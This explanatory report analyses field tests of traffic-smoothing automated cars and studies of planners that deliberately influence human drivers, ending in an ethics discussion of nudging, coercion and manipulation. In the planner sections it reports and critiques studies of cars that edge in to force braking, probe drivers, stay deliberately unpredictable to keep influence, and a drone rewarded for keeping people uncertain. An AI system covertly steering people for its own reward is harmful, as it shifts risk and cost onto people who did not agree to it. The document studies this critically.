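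In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) credit Jang and colleagues' field test with cutting carbon dioxide (CO₂) by 12–16%, but do not say which vehicles the figure covers or what the baseline was. In their 2024 paper, Jang and colleagues report only the trends described above for the road test. Their 9.1% figure comes from the simulation, so designers and officials should not cite it as a saving by Nashville commuters.

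*Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* (2025) describes one automated car driving on I-24 at rush hour as part of the same experiment. According to its abstract, the car effectively dissipated stop-and-go waves, reducing the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. The abstract doesn't give the size of the reduction or the baseline. One advantage of testing a single car is that the drivers just ahead of it and just behind it meet the same wave moments apart, so the drivers ahead provide a natural baseline for those behind. But such a test can't show whether traffic a kilometre back, or in the next lane, is better off.

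### Why comparing days doesn't solve the problem

Jang and colleagues also compare whole days, despite their own warning. Speeds and accelerations varied less on Friday 18 November, when all 100 cars ran the controller, than on Tuesday 15 November, when bad weather kept the fleet off the road. The team concedes that the weather makes Tuesday a poor baseline. Some controlled cars may also have been on the road that day, because the team's schedule lists eight cars testing the controller.

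Monday 14 November is also a useful baseline, but it differs because more than 80 of the Rogues were on the road that morning using ordinary adaptive cruise control. Gunter and colleagues found that such systems can amplify waves, so an improvement from Monday to Friday could mean that the new controller was better than a commercial one but no better than a human driver.

The system also worked differently from day to day. Jang and colleagues' fault log for 16 November includes a server outage of about ten minutes and places where the software mistook eastbound cars for westbound ones. On 17 November, the speed planner's server responded slowly or not at all. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' explanation that engagement was higher that day because drivers had become more comfortable with the automation and traffic information was reaching the cars more reliably. Whichever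 account is right, engagement depended on how people felt and on software faults, and was not assigned at random.

The fuel figures are also estimates, because commuters' cars on I-24 carried no fuel recorders. The team classified each vehicle from the video and used formulas to calculate its fuel use from its speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road. Lee and colleagues report that these formulas agree to within 4% with a detailed vehicle simulation on flat roads. That comparison tests one model against another, and the inputs also contain errors. Part of the formula grows with the square of acceleration, which is calculated from camera tracks that software has joined and smoothed. Too much smoothing would make the estimate of fuel wasted in waves too low, and too little would make it too high.

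### How much there is to save

Ji and colleagues instead took the traffic that occurred as the baseline and calculated what a smoother version of each journey would have saved. Their data come from the same I-24 cameras and cover weekday mornings from 6 to 10 a.m. between 17 May and 19 July 2024. After excluding holidays and days with major disruption, they had 40 days.

They did not follow individual cars. They divided the road into cells of 0.02 miles and 4 seconds, worked out the average speed in each cell, and released an imaginary vehicle into this pattern every 4 seconds. This gave them more than 500,000 reconstructed journeys, from which they analysed those averaging less than 50 mph. For each one, they calculated a smoother journey with the same start, finish and travel time. Writing $x_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for the original vehicle's position and $x(t)$ for the smoothed one's, they required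 at every moment that

$$x_{\text{ref}}(t) - \delta \;\le\; x(t) \;\le\; x_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

The right-hand side stops the smoothed vehicle from overtaking the original, since it can't drive through the queue ahead. The left-hand side stops it from falling behind by more than $\delta$, the maximum extra gap. Within those limits and realistic limits on braking and acceleration, the calculation finds the journey that stays closest to its average speed without abrupt changes.

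Ji and colleagues then estimated emissions for both versions with MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard vehicle-emissions model, in which a cut in CO₂ is equivalent to a cut in fuel use. The table gives the reductions for passenger cars. The first column of figures shows the range of averages across lanes, and the other two show one example journey.

| Pollutant | All days, extra gap up to 0.1 miles | One journey, up to 0.1 miles | One journey, up to 0.2 miles |
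|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ | 9.8–14.1% | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Carbon monoxide | 12.9–25.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Hydrocarbons | 24.3–29.8% | 31.6% | 41.4% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 29.4–36.0% | 44.1% | 54.5% |

An extra gap of 0.02 miles, or about 32 metres, cuts CO₂ by 6–11% depending on the lane, roughly half to 60% of what a gap 25 times as long would achieve. Under the 0.1-mile limit, the calculated cut is about 11% for a passenger car, but 26% for a short-haul articulated lorry and 32% for a smaller diesel truck. Ji and colleagues suggest starting with trucks, which usually have well-trained drivers and tend to use the right-hand lanes, where the possible savings are also larger.

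Daily savings ranged from 2.5% to about 17%. The worst day was 6 June, when an incident further along the road closed several lanes. In very slow traffic, the calculated saving could disappear or become a small loss, because no reasonable gap can absorb a long standstill. The best days had only one or two mild waves, and Ji and colleagues note that part of the saving on those days seems to come from steadier driving between waves.

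The estimates are well below the 40% fuel saving in the best ring run, and Ji and colleagues point to one likely reason. The ring experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as they typically find on real motorways. Even a single wave on a 260-metre circle amounts to about six per mile. A driver on the ring was nearly always braking for a wave or accelerating out of one, so removing it improved almost the whole drive. A motorway driver may cover long distances between waves, where damping them saves little fuel. The ring cars also all stayed below 30 mph. A designer therefore can't assume that each car on a motorway would save as much fuel as the cars on the ring.

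Ji and colleagues' range is a better guide to what is possible, but it covers only the saving for the vehicle that drives smoothly, not what other drivers would gain. The drivers behind it might save a similar amount if they followed smoothly, or less if they braked and closed gaps as usual. Ji and colleagues regard their estimate as conservative because it ignores the larger benefits that could arise if many vehicles drove this way. But it is optimistic in assuming that nobody moves into the gap ahead of the vehicle and that the whole journey, including every wave, is known in advance. The speed planner on I-24 had to work partly with data that were three minutes old.

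### The drivers behind the gap

At 30 mph, an extra 0.1 miles adds 12 seconds to a car's normal gap. The driver behind sees a long stretch of open road that the car in front is not using. Ji and colleagues warn that other vehicles will move into such a gap and that impatient drivers will tailgate the car that leaves it. They add that an earlier field study observed both.

The study they cite, *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* (Nice, Gunter and colleagues, 2024), shares an author with their own paper. Nice and colleagues warn that a speed low enough to damp a wave may be too low for safety and comfort when neighbouring lanes are moving much faster, so their controller looks for a compromise. It uses the speed of nearby traffic, estimated from the car's own sensors, and a recommended speed from the road's existing variable speed limit system. The team ran it on two cars in heavy multi-lane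 congestion. Ji and colleagues don't say how often cut-ins or tailgating occurred. The road results from the 100-car test that Lee and colleagues and Jang and colleagues report don't cover them either, so nobody can yet weigh those risks against the fuel savings.

Some drivers lose more than others. A driver stuck behind the gap arrives no later if the controlled car closes it again by the end of the congestion. Ji and colleagues assume this by fixing the travel time in their calculation, but it may not happen on a real road. Each vehicle that cuts in moves everyone behind it back one place, which delays them by a second or two, and the controlled car may then slow down to rebuild its gap. The driver who cuts in gains time and leaves a space in the lane they came from. Those who lose time are mostly people who stay in their lane, including lorry drivers who can't easily change lanes. They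 may still save fuel because traffic is smoother, but that doesn't make up for the lost time if they are late for work.

Safety risks are also distributed differently. A tailgater endangers the people in both the controlled car and their own, and a sudden cut-in can force drivers in two lanes to brake. The gap-keeping car would create these situations even if it never made a driving error. Since a short gap delivers much of the calculated benefit, a designer who wants a longer one should have to show that the extra fuel saving justifies the extra cut-ins.

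### What a reviewer should ask for

The most useful thing a reviewer could demand is a random schedule. On I-24, the cars' software already checked with the server before allowing the controller to act, so the server could have switched the whole fleet's controllers on and off in randomly ordered blocks of time while the same cars stayed in traffic. Analysts would compare all the traffic in "on" blocks with all the traffic in "off" blocks, whether or not each driver had followed instructions, because excluding drivers who switched the controller off would bring back the original bias. They would also need to discard data from a period after each switch so that old waves could clear.

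The schedule would have to run for many mornings, because the potential saving alone can range from 2.5% on one day to 17% on another, and three days of testing can't give a reliable average. The operator should also state in advance whether people or ordinary cruise control will drive the cars in "off" blocks, and preferably test both. Otherwise a carmaker whose existing cruise control makes waves worse could report a large benefit just by comparing the new system with the old one.

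For each block, the reviewer should receive:

- fuel per kilometre and travel time, side by side, for all vehicles in every lane and at the nearby ramps
- the same figures for the first few drivers behind each controlled car
- the number of cut-ins per kilometre, the time gaps that following drivers keep, and the number of hard-braking events
- the extra gaps that the controlled cars opened, including the longest
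- the share of traffic that was under control at the time, leaving out cars with the controller off
- every wave that met a controlled car, including those that grew
- a log of software and communication faults.

Volunteers driving ordinary cars with fuel recorders would show whether the modelled savings are real. They could also record complete journeys, which the cameras on I-24 rarely capture. The operator should report the average change in travel time, how many drivers lost time, and how much they lost, because a small average gain can hide a regular delay for the people who always end up behind the gap.

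## Planning a manoeuvre to change one driver's next move

The gap-keeping car works the same way whoever is driving behind it, but the merging car's software has to predict whether one particular person will brake. That prediction determines whether the car moves over.

Older planners treated other vehicles as moving obstacles. They predicted each one's path, often by assuming that it would hold its speed, and chose a route that stayed out of the way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that this makes an automated car defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret. In dense traffic such a car may wait a long time, because a gap often opens only after a car starts to move over. The influence-aware planner that Sadigh and colleagues propose treats the other driver's reaction as something the car can cause.

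### Predicting the driver's reply

The planner needs some account of what the driver wants. Sadigh and colleagues use a reward function, which scores each moment of driving from the driver's point of view:

$$r_H = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $x$ holds both cars' positions, headings and speeds, $u_R$ is the automated car's steering and acceleration, and $u_H$ is the driver's. $\phi$ lists quantities a driver plausibly cares about, such as distance from the edge of the road and from the middle of the lane, the difference between the car's speed and the limit, and how close other cars are. The weights $w$ set how much each one counts.

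The software works out the weights from recorded driving, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the weights that make the recorded driving as likely as possible, on the assumption that people usually choose actions that score well:

$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)\big)}{\int \exp\big(R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\big)\, d\tilde u_H}$$

$R_H$ is the driver's total score over the next few moments, and $x_0$ is the starting situation. Under this formula, an action that scores one point lower is about 2.7 times less likely. If the recorded driver always leaves plenty of room, the method puts a heavy penalty on closeness. The recordings for the 2016 planner came from one person driving in a simulator.

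The planner then predicts the driver's best response to each manoeuvre, and picks the manoeuvre with the best result for the car:

$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

$R_R$ is the automated car's own total score. The influence comes from the second formula, where the car's score depends on the driver's response. A manoeuvre that would be useless if the driver carried on can still score highest when the model predicts that the driver will brake.

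There are too many possible manoeuvres to test one by one, so the software starts from one plan and improves it in small steps. For that it needs to know how the driver's best response shifts when the plan shifts:

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

For example, an invented driver might have the score $-b^2 - (2m - b)^2$, where $b$ is braking in m/s² and $m$ is how many metres the automated car has moved over. The first term represents the driver's dislike of braking, and the second represents the discomfort of having a car so close, which braking relieves. The second derivative with respect to $b$ is −4 and the mixed derivative is 4, so the formula gives 1. This driver therefore brakes 0.1 m/s² harder for every extra 10 centimetres the car moves over, and the planner can calculate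 how far the car must move to produce the required braking.

The car carries out only the first step of its plan before recalculating, so if a driver doesn't brake as predicted, the next plan changes.

Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The modelled driver responds to the car's actual plan for the next few moments, as if that plan were visible. Sadigh and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the plan covers only a short time, so a driver can guess the rest from how the car is moving. A full game, in which each side reasons about the other, takes too long to solve, and people don't solve such games while driving anyway. The researchers accept that their model would fail against a driver who was trying to outwit the car.

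### When edging in pays

Suppose that edging into the next lane is worth 5 points to the automated car if the driver there brakes and costs it 20 if the driver does not, while waiting scores 0. (These numbers are invented.) If $p$ is the chance that the driver doesn't brake, edging in scores on average

$$5(1 - p) - 20p = 5 - 25p$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is below 0.2. With a 10% chance of not braking, edging in is worth 2.5 points, and with a 30% chance it loses 2.5. None of these scores includes what braking costs the other driver, although a designer could add that.

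The 2016 planner plans around the driver's single best response instead of making this calculation. For a driver who brakes 70% of the time, it would predict braking and value the manoeuvre at 5 points, when the true average is a loss. Sadigh and colleagues say that planning with probabilities and estimating each driver's style are important next steps.

Whether edging in is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss from failure as well as its probability. In general, it is worthwhile when $p$ is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the car can pull back safely when the driver keeps coming, failure might lose only 1 point, and edging in would be worthwhile for any $p$ below 0.83. A car that can always retreat would therefore benefit, on average, from trying the manoeuvre on almost every driver.

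Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, take up the question of driving style. Their planner starts with several possible types of driver, such as attentive and distracted, and assigns a probability $b(\theta)$ to each type $\theta$. After every move it updates those probabilities according to how well each type would explain what the driver did:

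$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

They also give the car a bonus for learning. If $H(b)$ measures how uncertain the planner is about the driver's type, the car's reward becomes

$$\lambda\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] + r_R$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the information is worth. The car may then inch forward at a junction, or drift slightly towards the next lane, mainly to see what the driver does.

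To continue the invented example, suppose 30% of drivers are distracted, and that attentive drivers fail to brake 5% of the time and distracted ones 60%. The overall chance of not braking is 21.5%, so the car should wait. Now suppose the car first drifts a little towards the lane, and 90% of attentive drivers ease off in response but only 20% of distracted ones do. If this driver eases off, the chance of not braking falls to about 10%, and edging in is worth about 2.5 points. If the driver doesn't ease off, the chance rises to about 48% and the car stays put. The probe therefore lets the car go ahead with the merge for about seven drivers in ten, instead of always waiting.

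The 2018 paper reports that probing was significantly better than passive observation at identifying drivers' types, and that it made the car more efficient. But probing also burdens the driver, who may slow down for a car that then does nothing, and who doesn't know it was a test.

### Ten people at a steering wheel

Sadigh and colleagues tested the 2016 planner on ten people who had held a driving licence for at least two years, using a simple two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the automated car's reward function covered only avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the other conditions, it also scored the human driver's actions.

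| Aim added to the car's reward | What the car did | Effect on the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | Lower speed (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Send the driver left or right | Blocked two lanes | Further left (p < 0.0001) or further right (p < 0.001) than in the control condition |
| Get the driver to cross a junction first | Backed up slightly | More drivers crossed first (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

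The planner changed what these ten people did in the tests, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The tests are much weaker evidence about drivers in general, because the large samples come from repeated drives by the same few people. The participants didn't slow down exactly as the model predicted, but a rough model learned from one person's driving was enough to push the ten people in the intended direction. A manufacturer therefore wouldn't need an accurate model of any driver to have this kind of effect.

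An automated car can influence human drivers even if nobody specifies that as a goal. Sadigh and colleagues found that influence also emerged when the car's only task was to reach its destination quickly, because merging in front of somebody who will brake is a fast way to get there. They didn't program the car to back up at the junction as a signal either; the calculation produced that move. An official who approves such a vehicle therefore can't rule out influence by checking that its reward function has no term for other drivers' behaviour.

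The experiment involved one automated car and one person, and the planner's score covers only those two. On a busy road, each driver queued behind the one who brakes may magnify the slowdown. A merge can therefore score well and still start the kind of wave that the gap-keeping car is meant to remove.

### Whose benefit the planner pursues

Nothing in the mathematics requires $R_R$ to be selfish. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, use the same planner to fit more vehicles onto the road. Automated cars can follow one another closely, at a distance $\bar h$, but they and human drivers need a longer distance $h$ in every other case. If $\alpha$ is the share of automated cars in a lane and the order of vehicles is random, an automated car follows another automated car with probability $\alpha^2$, and a lane of length $d$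 holds

$$c(\alpha) = \frac{d}{L + \alpha^2 \bar h + (1 - \alpha^2)\, h}$$

vehicles of length $L$. If all the automated cars drive together in one long line, almost every one of them gets the short distance, and $\alpha$ replaces $\alpha^2$.

Suppose half the cars in a lane are automated, every car is 5 metres long, and the gap is 5 metres when one automated car follows another and 35 metres otherwise. A kilometre of the lane holds about 31 cars in random order and 40 with the automated cars grouped together. To group themselves, the automated cars have to make human drivers change lanes, slow down or speed up. For example, an automated car can slow down in front of an impatient driver until that driver moves over. Each automated car influences one human driver at a time, and a central controller passes simple messages between the automated cars.

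Lazar and colleagues also prove limits on the benefit. Sorting vehicles into lanes and reordering them can at most double a road's capacity, compared with spreading automated cars evenly across the lanes in random order. The doubling would require vehicles with no length that follow one another with no gap. Once vehicles are in the best lanes, at most one lane still mixes automated and human-driven cars, so there is little left to reorder. On a road with $n$ lanes, reordering then multiplies capacity by at most $2n/(2n-1)$, a 20% gain on three lanes. With the distances in the example, their tighter formula gives about 9%. A designer should ask whether that 9% justifies influencing individual drivers, particularly since lane sorting might be possible without such influence, by giving automated cars their own lane.

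The extra capacity also matters only when the road is nearly full, and bunching automated cars together usually makes them worse at damping traffic waves. "Everyone's benefit" can therefore mean at least two things, more capacity or smaller waves, and these call for opposite manoeuvres. Lazar and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulation. They write that it can "manipulate" the human driver's actions, but whether this is manipulation in the ethical sense is a separate question.

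A planner can also pursue a shared aim without burdening the drivers it influences. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes work on "altruistic" automated cars, whose users accept a longer route, perhaps in return for a lower fare, so that the shorter one stays clear for human drivers. In simulations, average delay was a quarter of the worst that selfish route choices could produce, but that comparison is a poor guide to the gain over ordinary traffic.

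Other planners try to find out how selfish each driver is. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe a driver by an angle $\varphi$, borrowed from social psychology, and assume that the driver maximises

$$\cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0°, only the driver's own reward counts, and at 45°, both drivers' rewards count equally. The software estimates the angle from how the person drives. Using this estimate reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%. Schwarting (2021), in *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, later studied agents that predict other people's intentions and implicitly communicate their own.

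Better predictions should make merging safer, since the car can leave aggressive drivers alone, but they also let it identify who will give way. In the invented example, a considerate driver has a low $p$, so the car gains most by edging in ahead of that person. If a whole fleet planned like this, considerate drivers would do most of the braking. Knowing that a driver is generous doesn't settle whether the car should take advantage of that. The same angle could instead describe the automated car, which would then give some weight to the other person's reward, much as the car in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* does when it slows and merges behind.

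### A brief slowing at a left turn

These planners assume that drivers respond predictably to small movements. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption. Nineteen people, aged 22 to 28, drove through a simulated city and made left turns across the path of an oncoming automated car. A truck blocked their view until the car was 80 metres away, and then they had to choose whether to turn in front of it or wait. The car was empty, had the right of way, and would arrive in either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds if it held its speed.

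In some trials the car held its speed. In others it braked at 4 m/s² for one second and then accelerated back to its original speed, or did the reverse. The researchers call these brief changes "nudges", in an engineering sense. In other trials the car slowed down or sped up for two seconds and stayed at the new speed. The team analysed nearly 3,800 decisions.

A brief slowing made drivers more likely to turn. Its coefficient of 0.5 in the statistical model means that a driver who would otherwise have turned 50% of the time would turn about 62% of the time. The long slowing would raise that 50% to about 82%, and the long acceleration would lower it to about 31%. There was no clear evidence that a brief acceleration changed drivers' decisions. A car that speeds up briefly to claim its right of way may therefore arrive sooner without deterring the other driver from turning in front of it.

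With the long slowing, drivers took about a quarter of a second longer to decide to go, and they pressed a button to report "confusing, weird, or unintuitive" behaviour far more often, mostly when they had chosen to wait. The brief slowing drew only slightly more complaints than constant speed and didn't measurably delay decisions.

A brief slowing also makes the gap look bigger than it is. The car that starts 4.5 seconds away at 17.8 m/s, for example, reaches its slowest speed, 13.8 m/s, after 1.25 seconds, when it is nearly 60 metres away. At that speed it would take another 4.3 seconds to arrive, but it takes only 3.5 because it speeds up again. Drivers who chose to go usually did so after about 0.6 seconds, when the difference was only about a tenth of a second, but one who hesitated and then judged by the car's current speed could be wrong by most of a second. Real drivers can see only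 what the car has done so far, whereas the driver in Sadigh and colleagues' model can't make this mistake because they respond to the whole plan, including the acceleration.

Zgonnikov and colleagues offer a different model of the driver, in which evidence for going or waiting builds up until it reaches a limit:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = 0.55\,\big(T + 0.005\,D - 6.8\big) + \text{noise}$$

$T$ is the time until the car would arrive at its current speed, in seconds, and $D$ is its distance in metres. The driver goes when $E$ reaches 1.3 and waits when it reaches −1.3. In the best-fitting version, $E$ starts about two-thirds of the way towards going, so drivers were inclined to turn before they had looked at the car for long. This may be because the experiment's instructions were to turn left every time. With the car 80 metres and 4.5 seconds away, the evidence drifts towards waiting at about 1 unit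 a second, and how often the driver still goes depends on the noise.

This model is useful to a planner because it gives the probabilities needed to calculate whether edging in is worthwhile. The team fitted it without data from the brief manoeuvres, but it still predicted fairly well how those manoeuvres affected drivers' choices. It predicted timing less accurately, and after a brief slowing it overestimated by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds how long people took to decide to wait.

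### Drivers learn what the car will do

A commuter might meet the same model of automated car every day, and a manoeuvre that works at first may stop working within days. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It calls a robot's policy influential if it meets two conditions: the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its original policy, and the person behaves differently from how they otherwise would. The person's own reward is not part of the definition. The cruise-control wave wouldn't count as influence, because it doesn't increase the car's reward. A manoeuvre that makes a driver brake for the car's benefit would count, and so would one that protects that driver from a crash, provided that the car's reward includes safety.

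They first tested a leader-follower planner of the kind that Sadigh and colleagues designed. It was rewarded more the slower the human driver went and penalised for collisions, which makes it a harsher version of the speed-holding car. Participants scored points for making progress. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. These ten first practised until they reliably got expert-level scores, so that later improvement wouldn't just reflect getting used to the simulator.

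Online participants passed the car significantly more often at the end than at the start on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout, where they had hardly ever yielded even at first. The ten drivers at the wheel made significantly more progress in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. The online participants had learned to ignore the car, while the drivers had learned to anticipate it and get round it.

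The planner's model of the driver was fixed, so it couldn't account for this. In the invented example, if learning raised a driver's chance of not braking from 10% to 30%, edging in would go from gaining 2.5 points on average to losing 2.5. A planner with the old model would still predict a gain and keep edging in.

Sagheb and colleagues' alternative models how the driver changes:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \varphi^t), \qquad \varphi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \varphi^t)$$

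The driver's action $a_H$ depends on the situation $s$ and a current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The strategy changes in response to the automated car's action $a_R$, according to rules $\varphi$ (a different quantity from Schwarting and colleagues' angle). The rules also change, so a driver might begin with "slow down if the car merges" and, after enough merges, switch to "speed up if the car merges". The planner can't observe $z$ or $\varphi$, so it keeps estimating both and chooses actions partly for their effect on later encounters.

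In simulation, this planner kept slowing the driver over 100 encounters and had fewer collisions than the fixed planner. The simulated driver became assertive when the car had merged in front more than three times in the last six encounters, and became passive after a crash. The test gave this planner an advantage because its model already included both assertive and passive drivers.

The test with people is more convincing. Twenty participants each drove 180 trials, 30 with each of three planners on a highway and 30 with each at an intersection. The adaptive planner held drivers back significantly more than either the fixed planner or a version of the fixed planner with random noise added to its movements. At the intersection, the car using the adaptive planner was still getting across first at the end of 30 trials, by which time drivers had learned to counter the other two planners. The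 adaptive planner also caused fewer collisions there than either of them, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy version.

The adaptive planner restored the influence, at least for 30 meetings within one session, but how it did so is less reassuring, because participants found the adaptive car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. In a related experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a small drone, and the team explicitly rewarded the drone for keeping people uncertain about its aims. It switched at random between yielding early and late, and it had to back away from people significantly less than a predictable drone did.

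Sagheb and colleagues conclude that people who can anticipate a robot can plan around it. Drivers also avoid crashes by anticipating other vehicles. A planner that keeps its influence by being hard to predict is therefore less safe to drive near, and the people exposed to that risk gain nothing from the influence. An approval test that covers only the first few encounters would miss the problem, because all three planners worked well at the start.

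### Punishing a driver who pushes in

Drivers can also learn to take advantage of a cautious car. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which a person and an automated car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever starts closer has the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group of 18, the car always backed off to avoid a collision. Most people soon noticed this and forced it off the bridge at nearly every chance. One explained that the car "would reverse as soon as I crossed the line".

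For the other 37 participants, the car followed the right-of-way rules until somebody forced it off the bridge. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and crawled across, honking the whole way, to hold the person's pay for that round to two cents. It then went back to cooperating if the person had stopped pushing in. The punishment policy solves

$$\max_{\pi_A:\; V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \,\le\, \theta} V_A\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big)$$

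where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the expected payoffs of the car and the person, $M(\pi_A)$ is the person's best response to the car's policy $\pi_A$, and $\theta$ is the cap on the person's pay. In other words, the car does as well as it can for itself while keeping the person at or below two cents. In this game that means blocking the bridge for 18 seconds. Without the cap, the best policy for the car is to take the bridge first every time, whoever has the right of way. A leader-follower planner that cares only about its own progress would therefore be the bully.

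Most of the people punished for pushing in stopped after a few rounds, while those in the control group carried on. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the punished group. In the punished group, 85% still thought the car had behaved fairly, nearly as many as the 91% in the control group. The honking may explain some of the effect, because the team didn't test it separately from the punishment. They noticed that without the honking, people didn't understand why the car was being slow.

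Sagheb and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that robots quickly lose their influence. That fits the cautious car but not the punishing one, which gained influence as people came to understand it. The difference seems to be that drivers who study a car that edges in and always retreats learn that it will back off if they don't yield, while those who study Cooper and colleagues' car learn that pushing in costs money. This is a problem for the merging car, because being able to retreat safely makes edging in worth trying, but retreating also teaches people to ignore it.

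Punishment would be much harder to justify on a real road. The car in the game met the same person 20 times in a row, but a real car would have to recognise a driver from an earlier encounter, perhaps by sharing number plates across a fleet. Blocking a bridge for 18 seconds would also punish everybody waiting behind.

A gentler approach is for the car to respond to other drivers in ways they already know. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that follows patterns from human driving to decide whether to yield at ambiguous intersections. In a virtual-reality simulator, drivers had significantly better experiences with this car than with one that always yielded or one that never did. Drivers can understand such a car but can't count on it to yield every time. However, a good experience in one session doesn't show that they would keep treating it well.

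### What a simulator leaves out

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and none of them was driving next to a real driverless car. They lost points or a few cents if they collided. Such low stakes could make them bolder than they would be in traffic, where someone with children in the back might keep braking for a pushy car long after Sagheb and colleagues' drivers had stopped giving way. The low stakes could equally hide panic. A real driver who brakes too hard or swerves can hit a third vehicle, which most of these tests didn't include.

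Sagheb and colleagues also gave participants their goal by awarding points for progress, then set the car to prevent that progress, so it made sense to resist. A commuter who isn't in a hurry may never work out how the car behaves. On the other hand, real drivers have months to learn and can tell each other what works. They may also fail to recognise an automated car, or assume every car of that make is automated, even when a person is driving. Sagheb and colleagues worry that cars which repeatedly merge in front of drivers could make drivers more aggressive, but none of these experiments measured how participants treated other human drivers afterwards.

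Experiments this size are too small to measure how often rare failures happen. The invented penalty of 20 points suits a failure that causes a bit of hard braking. Suppose instead that failure means a crash, and that a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a successful merge is good. Edging in is then worthwhile only if fewer than about one driver in 10,000 fails to respond. To be 95% confident of that, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a single failure. That is roughly eight times the number of decisions Zgonnikov and colleagues collected, and it would require far more than 19 drivers.

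## Deciding whether the influence is manipulative

A manufacturer could show that its merging car never causes a crash and saves time overall, but a driver who braked for it might still object to the means, feeling tricked or bullied. Engineers speak loosely of cars that "nudge" or "manipulate" drivers. In ethics these words mean quite different things, and "coercion" describes what some cars do better than either.

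### Nudging, forcing and manipulating

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, introduced the term "nudge" in a 2008 book. A nudge is a change to the setting of a choice that predictably shifts what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food where customers will see it first. Congiu and Moscati (2022) report in *A Review of Nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein also say perfectly rational people would ignore a nudge.

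Roads already have nudges. On a dangerous stretch of Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, the city painted lines that get closer together on the curves. Drivers feel as if they are speeding up, so they slow down (Vancouver Magazine, 2009). Eye magazine (2009) describes this reaction as subconscious, but the lines don't prevent drivers from going faster.

None of the three cars is a nudge in this sense. A driver slows behind the gap-keeping car because it is slower and in the way, and a perfectly rational driver would do the same. The merging car makes it dangerous not to brake, and the speed-holding car occupies the road ahead. All three change what the driver can safely do, whereas the painted lines change only how the road looks. A company that says its cars "nudge" traffic therefore understates how strongly they influence drivers.

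The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in an influential 2010 critique that even a real nudge can reduce people's autonomy, though it hardly affects their freedom. Freedom here means the options a person has, and autonomy means the person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Collins (2018) quotes the critique at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary subliminal television message that makes people brush their teeth. A driver who resents the law still decides to buckle up, though from a limited set of options. The message forbids nothing, but they find it more alarming because it interferes with people's control over their own thinking. Gingerich (2015) quotes their view that such interference is, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. A reviewer therefore shouldn't excuse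 an influence just because it is gentle.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can turn it down. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she has left them only one acceptable option. If she makes the same threat without having the power to fire anyone, she is manipulating them through a false belief. People who are coerced know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they complied, while people who are manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did.

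### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence can be open even if people don't know exactly how it works. Smokers may know nothing about the psychology of graphic health warnings, but they understand roughly who put them on the packet and why. If it came out that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, people would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures were the same. The real purpose would violate an assumption they could normally rely on.

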